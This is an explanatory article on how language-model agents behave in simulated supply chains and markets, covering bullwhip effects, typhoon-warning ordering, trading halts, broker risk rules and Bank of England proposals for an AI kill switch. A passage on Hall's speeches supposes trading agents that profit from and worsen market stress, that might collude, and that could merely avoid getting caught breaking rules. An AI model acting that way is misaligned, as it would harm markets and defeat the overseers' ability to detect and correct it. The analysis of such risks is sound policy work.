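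The BIS has started a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank that could help answer this. *Project Logos* (2026) will compare how rule-based and language-model asset managers in a simulated market divide money between investments, interpret information and respond to limits on their choices. According to the project's poster, the researchers will also study what makes agents act alike, whether they amplify stress, and how to change their behaviour. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, that the work could explore whether agents' goals should take account of public policy and whether markets need new automatic safeguards.

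The project was still under way in June 2026, and BIS had not announced any results. Because the project focuses on how funds divide their money, it may be more useful for studying selling over days or weeks than for studying crashes that last minutes.

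## Language-model agents placing supply-chain orders

Sterman used the beer game to show that people overlook goods they have already ordered. Researchers can also use it to compare people with language models. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with agents that used the same model. Each week, each agent read a short description of its costs, stock, backlog and latest incoming order, and replied with the number of cases to order. It could not see the other companies' stock.

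Long and colleagues compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams. In some games, they also told every agent what customers had just bought and capped each agent's spending. These are the average costs over 20 weeks:

| Players | No help | Shared demand and spending cap |
|---|---|---|
| Students | $3,207 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,063 |
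| Small Qwen model | $728 | $652 |

The best set-up cost 80% less than the students' average. The paper identifies the model used in it as Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B in the results. Older models did much worse than the students, with average costs of $7,093 for GPT-4o mini and $11,743 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Four of the 11 student teams spent more than $4,700 each, which raised the students' average and made the agents look better by comparison. The median team spent $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick spent without help. The best team spent $696, only 7% more than the agents' best set-up. Beating people at this game is also fairly easy, since following the simple rule in Sterman's study cost about 90% less than his human teams spent.

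### Different results from the same game

When Long and colleagues repeated a game with the same model, prompt and customer demand, the total cost could vary widely. In the 20-week games, its standard deviation ranged from 13% of the average with GPT-4o mini to 46% with Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick is one of the newer models, although the paper's text describes this variability as a problem with earlier ones. GPT-4o mini's costs were consistently high. In 30 games of 25 weeks, GPT-5 mini's average cost was $3,927 and its worst was $8,644.

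Long and colleagues call the underlying pattern "agent bullwhip". It concerns how much a company's order for the same week varies from one run to another, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much its orders vary from week to week within one game. With Qwen-3 4B, the differences between runs were small for the retailer, larger for the wholesaler, and largest for the distributor and factory. They also tended to grow as the game went on. The same thing happened when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand could not have been the cause.

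A short example shows how one odd order can do this. Suppose customers buy 100 units every week, and the retailer's agent orders 104 for no good reason. The following week it notices the four extra units on their way and orders 96. The other three companies make no mistakes and follow a simplified version of the rule that Long and colleagues analyse:

1. Each company's forecast starts at 100. When an order arrives, the company compares it with the forecast.
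2. It orders enough to replace what its customer wants, plus the difference between that order and the forecast, because it now expects demand to stay higher or lower while it waits for deliveries.
3. Its new forecast is halfway between the old forecast and the latest order.

Leaving out the delay between companies, the orders are:

| Company | First order affected | Next order | Order after that |
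|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 104 | 96 | 100 |
| Wholesaler | 108 | 90 | 101 |
| Distributor | 116 | 76 | 105 |
| Factory | 132 | 44 | 118 |

The retailer orders 104 units, four more than the wholesaler forecast, so the wholesaler adds another four and orders 108. It then raises its forecast to 102. When the retailer orders 96, six below that forecast, the wholesaler subtracts another six and orders 90. By the time the error reaches the factory, four unnecessary units have become a swing from 132 to 44.

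In another run with identical customers, the retailer's agent might order 100 as usual, and the other agents' orders would also stay at their usual level. The factory's order would then differ by 32 units between the two runs. If the other agents also make random errors, each adds its own to the errors in the orders it receives. With the settings used here and equally variable errors from all four agents, Long and colleagues' formula gives a variance between runs that is more than 100 times as large at the factory as at the retailer.

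### Voting, spending caps and training

To reduce differences between runs, Long and colleagues asked the model for several answers for every order and used the most common one. Large differences remained with ten answers per order and with 100. Using the median answer gave similar results.

They argue that the model lacks a stable ordering policy, and that more answers only repeat its faulty reasoning. That explains why voting doesn't make the orders good, but not why they vary between runs, since a model that made the same mistake every time would be consistent. The orders may vary partly because some decisions are close. If 55% of a model's answers are "order 8" and 45% are "order 20", a vote among ten answers would choose 20 about a quarter of the time, not counting ties, and a vote among 100 would do so about 13% of the time. The companies' inventories then differ between runs, so the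 agents face different situations the following week, and later votes cannot undo the difference.

Two other remedies worked better. One was a cap that limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand. When an agent runs out of beer and tries to place a huge order, the cap keeps most of that order from reaching its supplier. The other was further training, in which the model played many simulated games and learned to favour decisions that led to lower costs than the same company's decisions in other games. These are the results for Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks:

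| Version | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Worst of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Spending cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Further training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The cap made costs about as consistent as training did, but training saved more money. Combining the two brought only a small further improvement. The researchers could choose a sensible cap because they knew what customers would buy, whereas a real firm has to guess. If the firm sets the cap too low, the agent cannot respond to a genuine rise in demand.

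Long and colleagues recommend training on the cost of the whole chain, but their best results came from scoring each decision by the later costs of the company that made it. In that version, a single model learned from the experience of all four companies, which probably helped it learn how their orders affect one another. When the researchers trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent firms might therefore get little benefit from training their own agents unless they share data.

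### Large orders, then none

A budget or credit limit doesn't necessarily keep orders steady. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a pilot study based on a classroom factory game, used four agents to run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods. The agents could not spend more cash than they had or order more than 60 units at once. Customers wanted about 12 units per period and went elsewhere if the retailer ran out.

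Amar tested three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, using three patterns of customer demand. Amar ran each pattern once in normal conditions and once with a fire that stopped the supplier's production for three periods. With the models, the variance of the retailer's orders was on average 7 to 25 times that of customer demand. It was 6 to 7 times with a textbook rule that restocks to a target, and equal to the variance of customer demand with a rule that ordered what customers had bought.

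Much of the difference came from ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39–60% of their decisions. One of Luna's retailers placed this series of orders: 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0. Placing an order cost nothing in this game, so the agents had none of a real firm's usual reasons to batch them.

The retailers still supplied at least 94% of what customers wanted in every game, with every model. A retailer that judged its agent only by how well it served customers could miss the trouble the agent was causing suppliers.

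Some apparent decisions were technical failures. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls produced no usable answer, and the game treated each one as an order for zero units. Amar fixed most of these problems and ran the games again, but seven DeepSeek calls still failed. A real ordering system could also mistake a failed call for a decision to order nothing.

Even without technical failures, the reruns differed sharply. With Luna and the same pattern of demand, the variance of the factory's orders was 6.9 times that of customer demand in one run and 113.4 times in another. The largest difference between runs was 17-fold, at the supplier. Three demand patterns are far too few to tell how a fire affects a particular model. The finding that DeepSeek amplified demand more than the textbook rule is more reliable, because it held at every company in both rounds.

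### When more information makes matters worse

Some information about the rest of the supply chain might help agents order more steadily. In Long and colleagues' experiments, telling every agent what customers had just bought reduced costs by 7–38%. Adding five weeks of sales history and an analysis of how much sales varied helped GPT-4o mini further, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with the latest sales alone. Information about other companies' stock and deliveries helped little and often made orders swing more.

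The effect can also depend on the attitude to risk in an agent's instructions. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, had agents play a 24-period beer game in which they were averse to risk, neutral towards it or willing to take it. Risk-averse agents ordered extra to avoid running out, while risk-seeking agents kept little stock. In some games, each agent could also see its supplier's stock, backlog and delivery times. The table shows the variance of orders as a multiple of the variance of customer demand:

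| Agents' attitude to risk | Retailer, without sharing | Retailer, with sharing | Factory, without sharing | Factory, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 6.1 | 4.8 | 54,216 | 378 |
| Neutral | 0.9 | 0.8 | 109 | 6.3 |
| Seeking | 1.5 | 2.4 | 246 | 112 |

Sharing information helped the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents at every stage. Among risk-seeking agents, it made the retailer's and wholesaler's orders more variable and the factory's less variable. The increase at the retailer could be due to chance, since it is much smaller than some of the differences between Amar's reruns. Wang and colleagues suggest that the risk-seeking agents overreacted to the extra information, which is plausible because an agent with little stock may rush to order when it sees that its supplier is also running low.

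For the figure to reach 54,216 with risk-averse agents, the standard deviation of the factory's orders must have been more than 500 units, even though customers bought only about four units per period. Each agent added a safety margin to orders that already included the previous agent's margin.

### Ordering before a typhoon

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tests how agents react to a written warning that may be wrong. In the paper's version of the beer game, an importer buys from an overseas factory through a port and sells to a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. Customers want four units a day on average, and an order takes four days to arrive.

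On day 11, every company receives a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. A closure would last from day 17 to day 19, and the backlog of cargo would take until about day 31 to clear. The importer therefore has only days 11 and 12 to order goods that will arrive before a closure.

A three-day closure would hold up 12 units, so with a 50% chance of closure the expected shortage is six. Joo and colleagues designed a benchmark in which each company restocks to a target and the importer raises its target by these six units. The other companies leave their targets unchanged because they can still buy from the importer while it has stock.

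The researchers ran four models on ten patterns of customer demand, with and without warnings. They reused a model's earlier answer whenever it faced an identical prompt, so the runs were the same until the warnings made them differ. The table shows the extra units ordered by all four companies during the warning period when the update said the storm was approaching. The cost figures cover all outcomes, weighted by how likely they were:

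| Chain | Extra units ordered | Average cost without a typhoon | Change in average cost due to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 14.0 | 593 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | 1,051 | +169 |

The warning raised costs with Opus and Sonnet for all ten demand patterns. The increases with Terra and Sol were small enough to be due to chance. Even the benchmark did only slightly better with half the extra stock, so preparing too much could raise costs by much more than preparing well could save.

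False alarms were costly because agents could not cancel orders they had already placed. When the update said the storm was turning away, the benchmark cut its orders below normal. Terra went back to ordering about the normal amount, while the other three models still ordered more than normal. If the port then stayed open, the agents' chains carried 1.3 to 3.8 times as much surplus stock as the benchmark's over the next 12 days. These false alarms accounted for 83–90% of the extra cost with Terra and Sol, and for a little under half with Opus and Sonnet.

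The update could also point away from the port before a closure, but by the time it arrived, the agents had already placed most of their extra orders. Even when the port closed, the warning saved none of the four chains any money, averaged over closures that followed either kind of update.

The companies that stocked up unnecessarily also harmed their suppliers. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler took goods from the importer just before and during the closure, when the importer could not replace them. An update that correctly predicted a closure tripled the importer's backlog. Sonnet's importer also ordered about two more units a day while the port was closed, although nothing could arrive until it reopened.

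Sterman's players made a similar mistake, counting about 34% of the goods they had on order. Terra, Sol and Opus counted between 47% and 90%, depending on the company. Sonnet's importer counted 27% and its wholesaler 13%, while its retailer and factory ordered more when more goods were already on the way. Four models are too few to establish that undercounting caused Sonnet's losses, but extra stock alone does not explain them. When the benchmark ordered as much extra as Sonnet, it lost 23–37, while Sonnet lost 169.

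### Smaller swings or less predictable ones

Joo and colleagues' results without a typhoon are the best evidence that better models can remove the bullwhip effect. With all four models, every company's orders varied less than customer demand. In the same chain, a rule based on Sterman's human players produced orders at the factory with 3.8 times the variance of demand.

The four chains had steadier orders, but their costs were 4–77% higher than under the textbook rule, mainly because Opus and Sonnet held more stock. The conditions were also favourable, since the prompt included how customer demand varied and how many goods the agents had on order. Amar's models, which amplified demand strongly, were smaller and played a different game, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the models themselves.

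Results from Long and colleagues and from Amar support the view that language models replace the old bullwhip effect with a less predictable one. A supplier can prepare for a rush of orders at the end of every month, but not for an order that might be 44 or 132 when customers and stock are the same. Joo and colleagues, however, recorded only one answer to each prompt, so they could not separate differences between runs from differences in demand. Their models might be much more consistent than the earlier ones.

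The evidence suggests that newer models can handle ordinary changes in demand smoothly, but an unusual message can still make them order too much. Their ability to respond to such messages is also the main reason to use them instead of a formula. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a test based on H&M clothing sales in which a standard formula counted 936 units and recommended ordering nothing, although that total included several lost shipments. A Gemini model detected that they had never arrived, reduced the count to 390 and ordered 210 more. The same flexibility can lead an agent to stock up after a warning about a port its shipments don't use.

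All of these experiments used short, simulated chains with one product and one company at each stage. Real shops compete for limited supplies, and if many of them used the same model, they could overreact to the same warning at once, much like the simulated traders that made correlated errors. But a real company can often cancel an order, find another supplier or have a person check an unusual request.

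### Ordering agents in use

Companies are automating more of their purchasing. *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that software from the start-up Atomic automates 90% of purchasing for DoorDash's DashMart shops, while employees handle the exceptions. *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores* (Stroh, 2026) reports that the discount chain uses software from Relex to manage ordering schedules and lead times. These systems may not be language-model agents, since suppliers also use the term "AI" for conventional forecasting.

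GrubMarket, a food supplier and software company, has a more limited tool that drafts food distributors' purchase orders from suppliers' documents and lets staff review each draft before creating an order, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders*. This review might catch an absurd quantity, but a reviewer who sees only one company's orders could easily approve an extra 4% without knowing how large that increase will become further up the supply chain.

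These reports show that firms are handing over purchasing decisions, but they give no figures on whether orders have become more or less variable. A supplier could measure this by comparing a customer's orders with the customer's sales before and after it adopted an agent. The customer could also test for agent bullwhip directly by giving its agent the same day's records many times and comparing the proposed orders before sending any.

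## Trading halts, order limits and kill switches

An exchange can limit how much all firms' agents sell in the same minute because every order in its market passes through it, whereas a firm can test and limit only its own agent. US exchanges have had automatic halts since October 1988, after the Task Force on the 1987 crash recommended them.

### Stopping the whole market

One of the main arguments for halts, from the economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, is that investors who send a buy order in a fast crash don't know what price they will pay, so those who think shares are cheap may hold back. A halt gives them time to enter bids at stated prices, and an auction then matches those bids with the waiting sell orders. With more bids in the order book, each share sold lowers the price less.

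The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times:

| In force from | Falls that stop trading |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points on the Dow |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow |
| 2013 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 |

In 1988, a 250-point fall in the Dow, about 12%, was enough to halt trading. By 27 October 1997, the threshold was 350 points, but the Dow had risen so far that this was only 4.5%. Trading stopped at 2:36 that afternoon and resumed half an hour later. The Dow then lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day. It rose by almost 5% the next day. The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds, but set them too high for the 9% fall of 6 May 2010 to trigger a halt. After 2:30 pm, even a 10% fall would not have halted trading.

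Under current rules, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the market falls 7% from the previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 pm. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

### Pausing a single share

The 2010 crash also led regulators to introduce pauses for single shares. The present system, Limit Up-Limit Down, sets a moving band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way for most of the day. A typical pause goes like this:

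1. A share's trades over the past five minutes average $40, so the band runs from $38 to $42. No exchange may carry out a trade outside it.
2. Heavy selling brings the cheapest offer down to $38, and a 15-second clock starts.
3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $38 within 15 seconds, trading continues.
4. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes, and every other US exchange stops trading it too.
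5. An auction reopens the share, say at $37.20. The new band runs from $35.34 to $39.06.

Nobody could have sold Accenture shares for a cent under these rules. But the band is set around the average price over the last five minutes, so it moves down with the price and stops only fast falls. A share that loses 1% a minute trades about 2.5% below that average, and can lose 10% in ten minutes without a pause. It would have to fall about 2% a minute to reach the edge of the band. For the same reason, the pause did little in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

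### The morning of 24 August 2015

The single-share pauses were tested hardest on a Monday morning, after Chinese shares fell more than 8% overnight. S&P 500 futures reached their 5% overnight limit shortly before New York opened, so traders lost their usual guide to what shares were worth. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange then opened late. The exchange had also used an emergency rule that let its market makers skip their usual pre-opening price estimates.

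The worst trouble came in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. They add up the prices of the shares the fund holds, and if the fund is cheaper, they buy it and sell those shares. That morning, they couldn't do this reliably because some of the shares had not started trading and trading in others had paused. Many market makers bid much lower prices for the funds or stopped bidding, just as investors' market orders and stop orders arrived.

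Two funds that tracked the S&P 500 fell by very different amounts, although both held the same companies. SPY, the largest, fell by at most 7.8% from Friday's close, while the iShares fund fell by about 26%. A third fund, which held equal amounts of each company in the index, fell by more than 40%. By the end of the day, trading had paused 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, mostly in funds. Each pause in a share made the funds that held it harder to price, and a pause in one fund stopped traders from using it to hedge purchases of another.

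The bands also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $95 a share, but the fund has reopened at $72 after a pause. With a 5% band, nobody can pay more than $75.60, even if every buyer knows the true value. If each reopening raises the price only to the top of the previous band, the fund needs five more pauses, or 25 minutes, before it can trade at $95.

The market-wide halt never took effect. The S&P 500 index fell by only 5.3% at its lowest, partly because it still used Friday's prices for companies whose shares had not started trading. Out-of-date prices had misled arbitrageurs in the same way on the morning of 19 October 1987.

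The exchanges made several changes over the next two years. If a share opens late, its first price band is now based on a recent trade or the previous close, instead of the midpoint between bids and offers that may be very far apart. After a pause, other exchanges must wait for the listing exchange's auction before they resume trading. If that auction can't match buyers with sellers, the exchange widens the range of permitted prices every five minutes until it can. The New York Stock Exchange dropped its emergency rule and stopped accepting stop orders, though brokers can still hold them.

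These changes should help a fund's price recover sooner, but its market makers will still struggle to value it when trading is paused in many of the stocks it holds.

### When a halt is near

Critics have long argued that a trading halt can pull the price towards the level that triggers it, because people hurry to sell before trading stops. The economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing worked out how this could happen even if all investors behave rationally.

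The model divides investors into optimists and pessimists. Optimists borrow money to buy shares, so they normally own most of them and largely set the price. But nobody can sell during a halt, and an indebted investor might be ruined if bad news arrived before trading resumed. The optimists therefore have to pay off their loans before the halt begins, by selling shares to the pessimists at a price the pessimists will accept.

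Suppose optimists value a share at $96, pessimists value it at $90, and trading stops if the price falls to $93. On a quiet day, the price stays close to $96. If bad news makes a halt likely, the optimists start selling to reduce their debts, and the price falls towards $90. This triggers the halt at $93, even though neither group's valuation has fallen much since that morning. In the full model, the possibility of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile even when a halt is not close. The effect is strongest when pessimists have little money.

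The model's result depends on investors having to repay all their debts before trading stops. Real investors might keep some debt through a 15-minute halt, and many could sell futures or foreign shares instead. A halt that lasts until the next day should have a stronger effect.

China's experience in January 2016 fits the model. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main share index and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within a quarter of an hour. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four days of trading. Investors had good reason to sell quickly, since the second threshold was close and would stop them from selling until the following day. But they were also worried about a falling currency, so the rule may not have caused all of the selling.

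The US market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. Each time, trading stopped after the market fell 7%, and the fall never reached the next threshold of 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the episodes and concluded that the system had worked as intended.

This is reassuring about what happens after a halt, but less informative about what happens as one approaches. On 9, 12 and 16 March, trading stopped within about five minutes of the opening because so much bad news had arrived overnight. Only the halt on 18 March, shortly before 1 pm, came late enough in the day that investors could have seen it approaching. There is also no similar market without the threshold to compare these days with. The gap between the US thresholds is three times as wide as the one in China, so the March evidence doesn't contradict the Chinese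 case.

### Limits at the trading firm

A halt affects everyone, including buyers. A narrower remedy is to stop faulty or oversized orders before they reach the exchange. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, gives this job to brokers with direct access to a market. They must check orders automatically before sending them, and block any that would:

- take a customer or the broker itself over a credit or capital limit set in advance
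- have an unreasonable price or size
- repeat an earlier order by mistake

The broker must control these checks itself, so a customer cannot switch them off to trade faster. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC brought its first case under this rule against Knight Capital in 2013.

The European Union's equivalent, known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 and covers trading algorithms as well as the orders they send. An investment firm must test an algorithm before using it or changing it substantially, and check that it won't contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also limit the price, value and size of each order and the number of messages its systems send. Staff must monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds. RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that lets the firm cancel all its open orders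 at once.

These checks work better against a single huge mistake, such as Citigroup's order in May 2022, than against many orders that are each reasonable. Suppose 1,500 people have each connected a language-model agent to a brokerage account, and each owns $30,000 of the same stock. A false report appears, and all the agents sell. The rule lets all $45 million of orders through, because each has a normal price and size, and the sales hardly affect the broker's credit limits when customers already own the shares.

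Rule 15c3-5 covers retail agents' orders but not the agents' shared behaviour. RTS 6 covers even less, because its duty to test algorithms falls on investment firms, and a private customer who connects an agent to an ordinary account generally isn't an investment firm. Neither rule covers the company that develops the language model, although an update to the model could suddenly change how thousands of agents trade.

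A kill switch also leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought, and if the firm is a market maker, the cancelled orders include bids that other traders need. Trading firms' automatic pauses had the same drawback on 6 May 2010.

### How the Bank of England's position changed

Regulators' early proposals for AI traders relied on firms to control their own agents. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), imagined two future agents built on neural networks.

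One of Hall's agents looks for assets priced above or below their true value. If it does better than human traders, investors move their money to agents like it. Prices become more accurate, but the traders become more alike and have to borrow more to maintain their returns. Hall compared this with the hedge fund LTCM, which used the most advanced methods of its day and almost collapsed in 1998. His second agent predicts what other traders will do. It might learn that turbulent markets are the most profitable and so make a shock worse, even if it behaves normally when markets are calm.

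Hall wanted firms to test such agents in simulated markets alongside other agents, and to search for conditions that make them misbehave. He also called for stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch, and said that a manager who chose a complex model should be accountable for what it did. Regulators or exchanges could have agents trained on their rule books, if tests could distinguish an agent that respects the rules from one that just avoids getting caught breaking them.

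Hall's remedies include stop-loss limits, but he also warned that traders with similar limits can set off a wave of selling, as stop-loss orders did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

Hall stressed that he was describing a possible future. The Bank's April 2025 report on AI in the financial system also warned that models might learn to profit from stress and act to cause it. For safeguards, it relied mainly on existing rules and closer monitoring. That October, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that AI currently posed no systemic risk to markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

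The Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected the accusation in April 2026 and said it was testing whether AI agents herd, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported.

In June, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent did. She raised the possibility of a market-wide control, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

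Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a Bank of England speech, *Principals and Agents*. According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee met eight days later. The *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes the use of AI agents in the most important parts of the financial system as still limited. But the committee accepts that agents could destabilise markets even if each did what its owner intended, because they might respond to the same information or to one another. It concluded that firms' controls would have to evolve and that somebody would have to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate, but it has not proposed any particular safeguard.

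The committee also wanted to be able to trace which agent had acted, for whom and with what permission. A market-wide AI kill switch would depend on such tracing, because an exchange can't block agents' orders unless it can tell them from other orders. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the switch and whether it blocks purchases as well as sales. Even with the switch on, owners could still log in and sell by hand.

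International work still concentrates on individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, began a consultation on responsible AI adoption on 10 June 2026. Its 12 practices include management oversight, testing and incident handling, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Even if a firm followed all 12, its agent could still sell at the same time as other firms' agents.

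US regulators have instead withdrawn two sets of proposed rules. After its 2013 consultation, the CFTC proposed that many automated traders register and keep their source code available for inspection. Firms objected strongly, and in 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal in favour of broad principles for exchanges. The SEC proposed rules in 2023 on conflicts of interest when brokers use predictive software, then withdrew them in 2025. Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced a bill in December 2023 that would have required US regulators to look for gaps in their rules on financial AI, but it did not become law in that Congress.

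### The case against new rules

There is a reasonable case for leaving the rules alone. Price bands and borrowing limits work the same way whether the trader is a person, a fixed rule or a language model, and few agents have much freedom yet. Business Quarter reported that in a survey the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026, 46% of the financial firms that answered in full used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. Those figures cover every kind of financial work, so the share of firms with agents that trade independently may be smaller still.

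The amplification of market moves that the FPC recorded in autumn 2026 also had familiar causes. Hedge funds added to a fall in AI companies' shares and a rise in French bond yields as they cut their debts, and leveraged exchange-traded funds appear to have deepened falls in South Korean shares. Regulators who concentrate on language models could neglect borrowing, which is already making market moves larger.

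The existing rules check firms and orders one at a time, which weakens this case. No regulator currently counts how many retail agents use the same model and hold the same share. Counting them would cost much less than a kill switch and would show whether one was needed.

Others object to halts themselves because they trap sellers. An investor who must repay a lender by the afternoon can't wait for a share to reopen, and may sell something else. The halt then protects one price but pushes down another, as the indebted fund in the earlier example spread a fall from shares to bonds. This is a good reason to keep halts short and apply them to linked markets together, as the US market-wide halt does for shares, options and share-index futures. It is a weaker reason to reject halts altogether, because sellers are also trapped when the order book is empty, and they get very low prices.

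### Why supply chains have no halt

Several supply-chain practices partly serve the purpose of a trading halt, though none is an exact equivalent. Allocation rules are the closest to an order limit. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in US hospitals. Baxter limited hospitals to a percentage of their usual orders and raised the percentage as supplies recovered. As with General Motors' dealers, a hospital gained nothing by inflating its order.

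A supplier can also make inflated orders expensive. During the chip shortage of 2021, Microchip Technology gave priority to customers who committed to 12 months of orders they couldn't cancel. A customer that had ordered the same chips from three suppliers would have had to pay for all of them. But an honest customer whose sales fall must also accept chips it no longer needs.

Spare stock acts like a market maker because it absorbs a surge without passing it on. Governments hold some of it for everyone's benefit. Most members of the International Energy Agency must keep oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and they jointly released some of these stocks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Few other goods have a reserve like this because somebody has to pay for stock that may never be used.

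When firms share sales data, a supplier can tell when a surge in orders comes from its customers' ordering rules rather than public demand. Firms can ignore this warning, unlike a trading halt. Spending caps like those that steadied ordering agents in Long and colleagues' experiments are stricter, but each firm sets its own.

Stopping orders across a whole supply chain would be difficult because no single exchange handles them all. Firms order through private contracts in many countries, and no single price or index could trigger a halt. A software company could pause all the ordering agents it runs, but not those of its competitors. Rival firms that agreed to cut their orders could break competition law.

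A halt would also cause the kind of swing in orders it was meant to prevent. The shop in the first section sells 100 units a week, has 200 on the shelf each Monday and waits three weeks for deliveries. If a halt blocks its order for one week, an agent that counts its supply line correctly orders 200 units the next week, the usual 100 plus the 100 it missed. The supplier receives orders for 0 and then 200 units, although customers keep buying 100 a week. Three weeks after the halt, no delivery arrives, and the shop sells the last of its stock.

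In supply chains, limits that slow the growth of orders are safer than a complete stop. A factory that loses a week's orders may be unable to make up the lost production, whereas a trader who waits 15 minutes still owns the same shares. A supplier could, for example, automatically accept increases of up to 20% a week and ask a person at the customer's firm to confirm anything larger. The check would still have to let real emergencies through, and each supplier would see only the orders sent to it.
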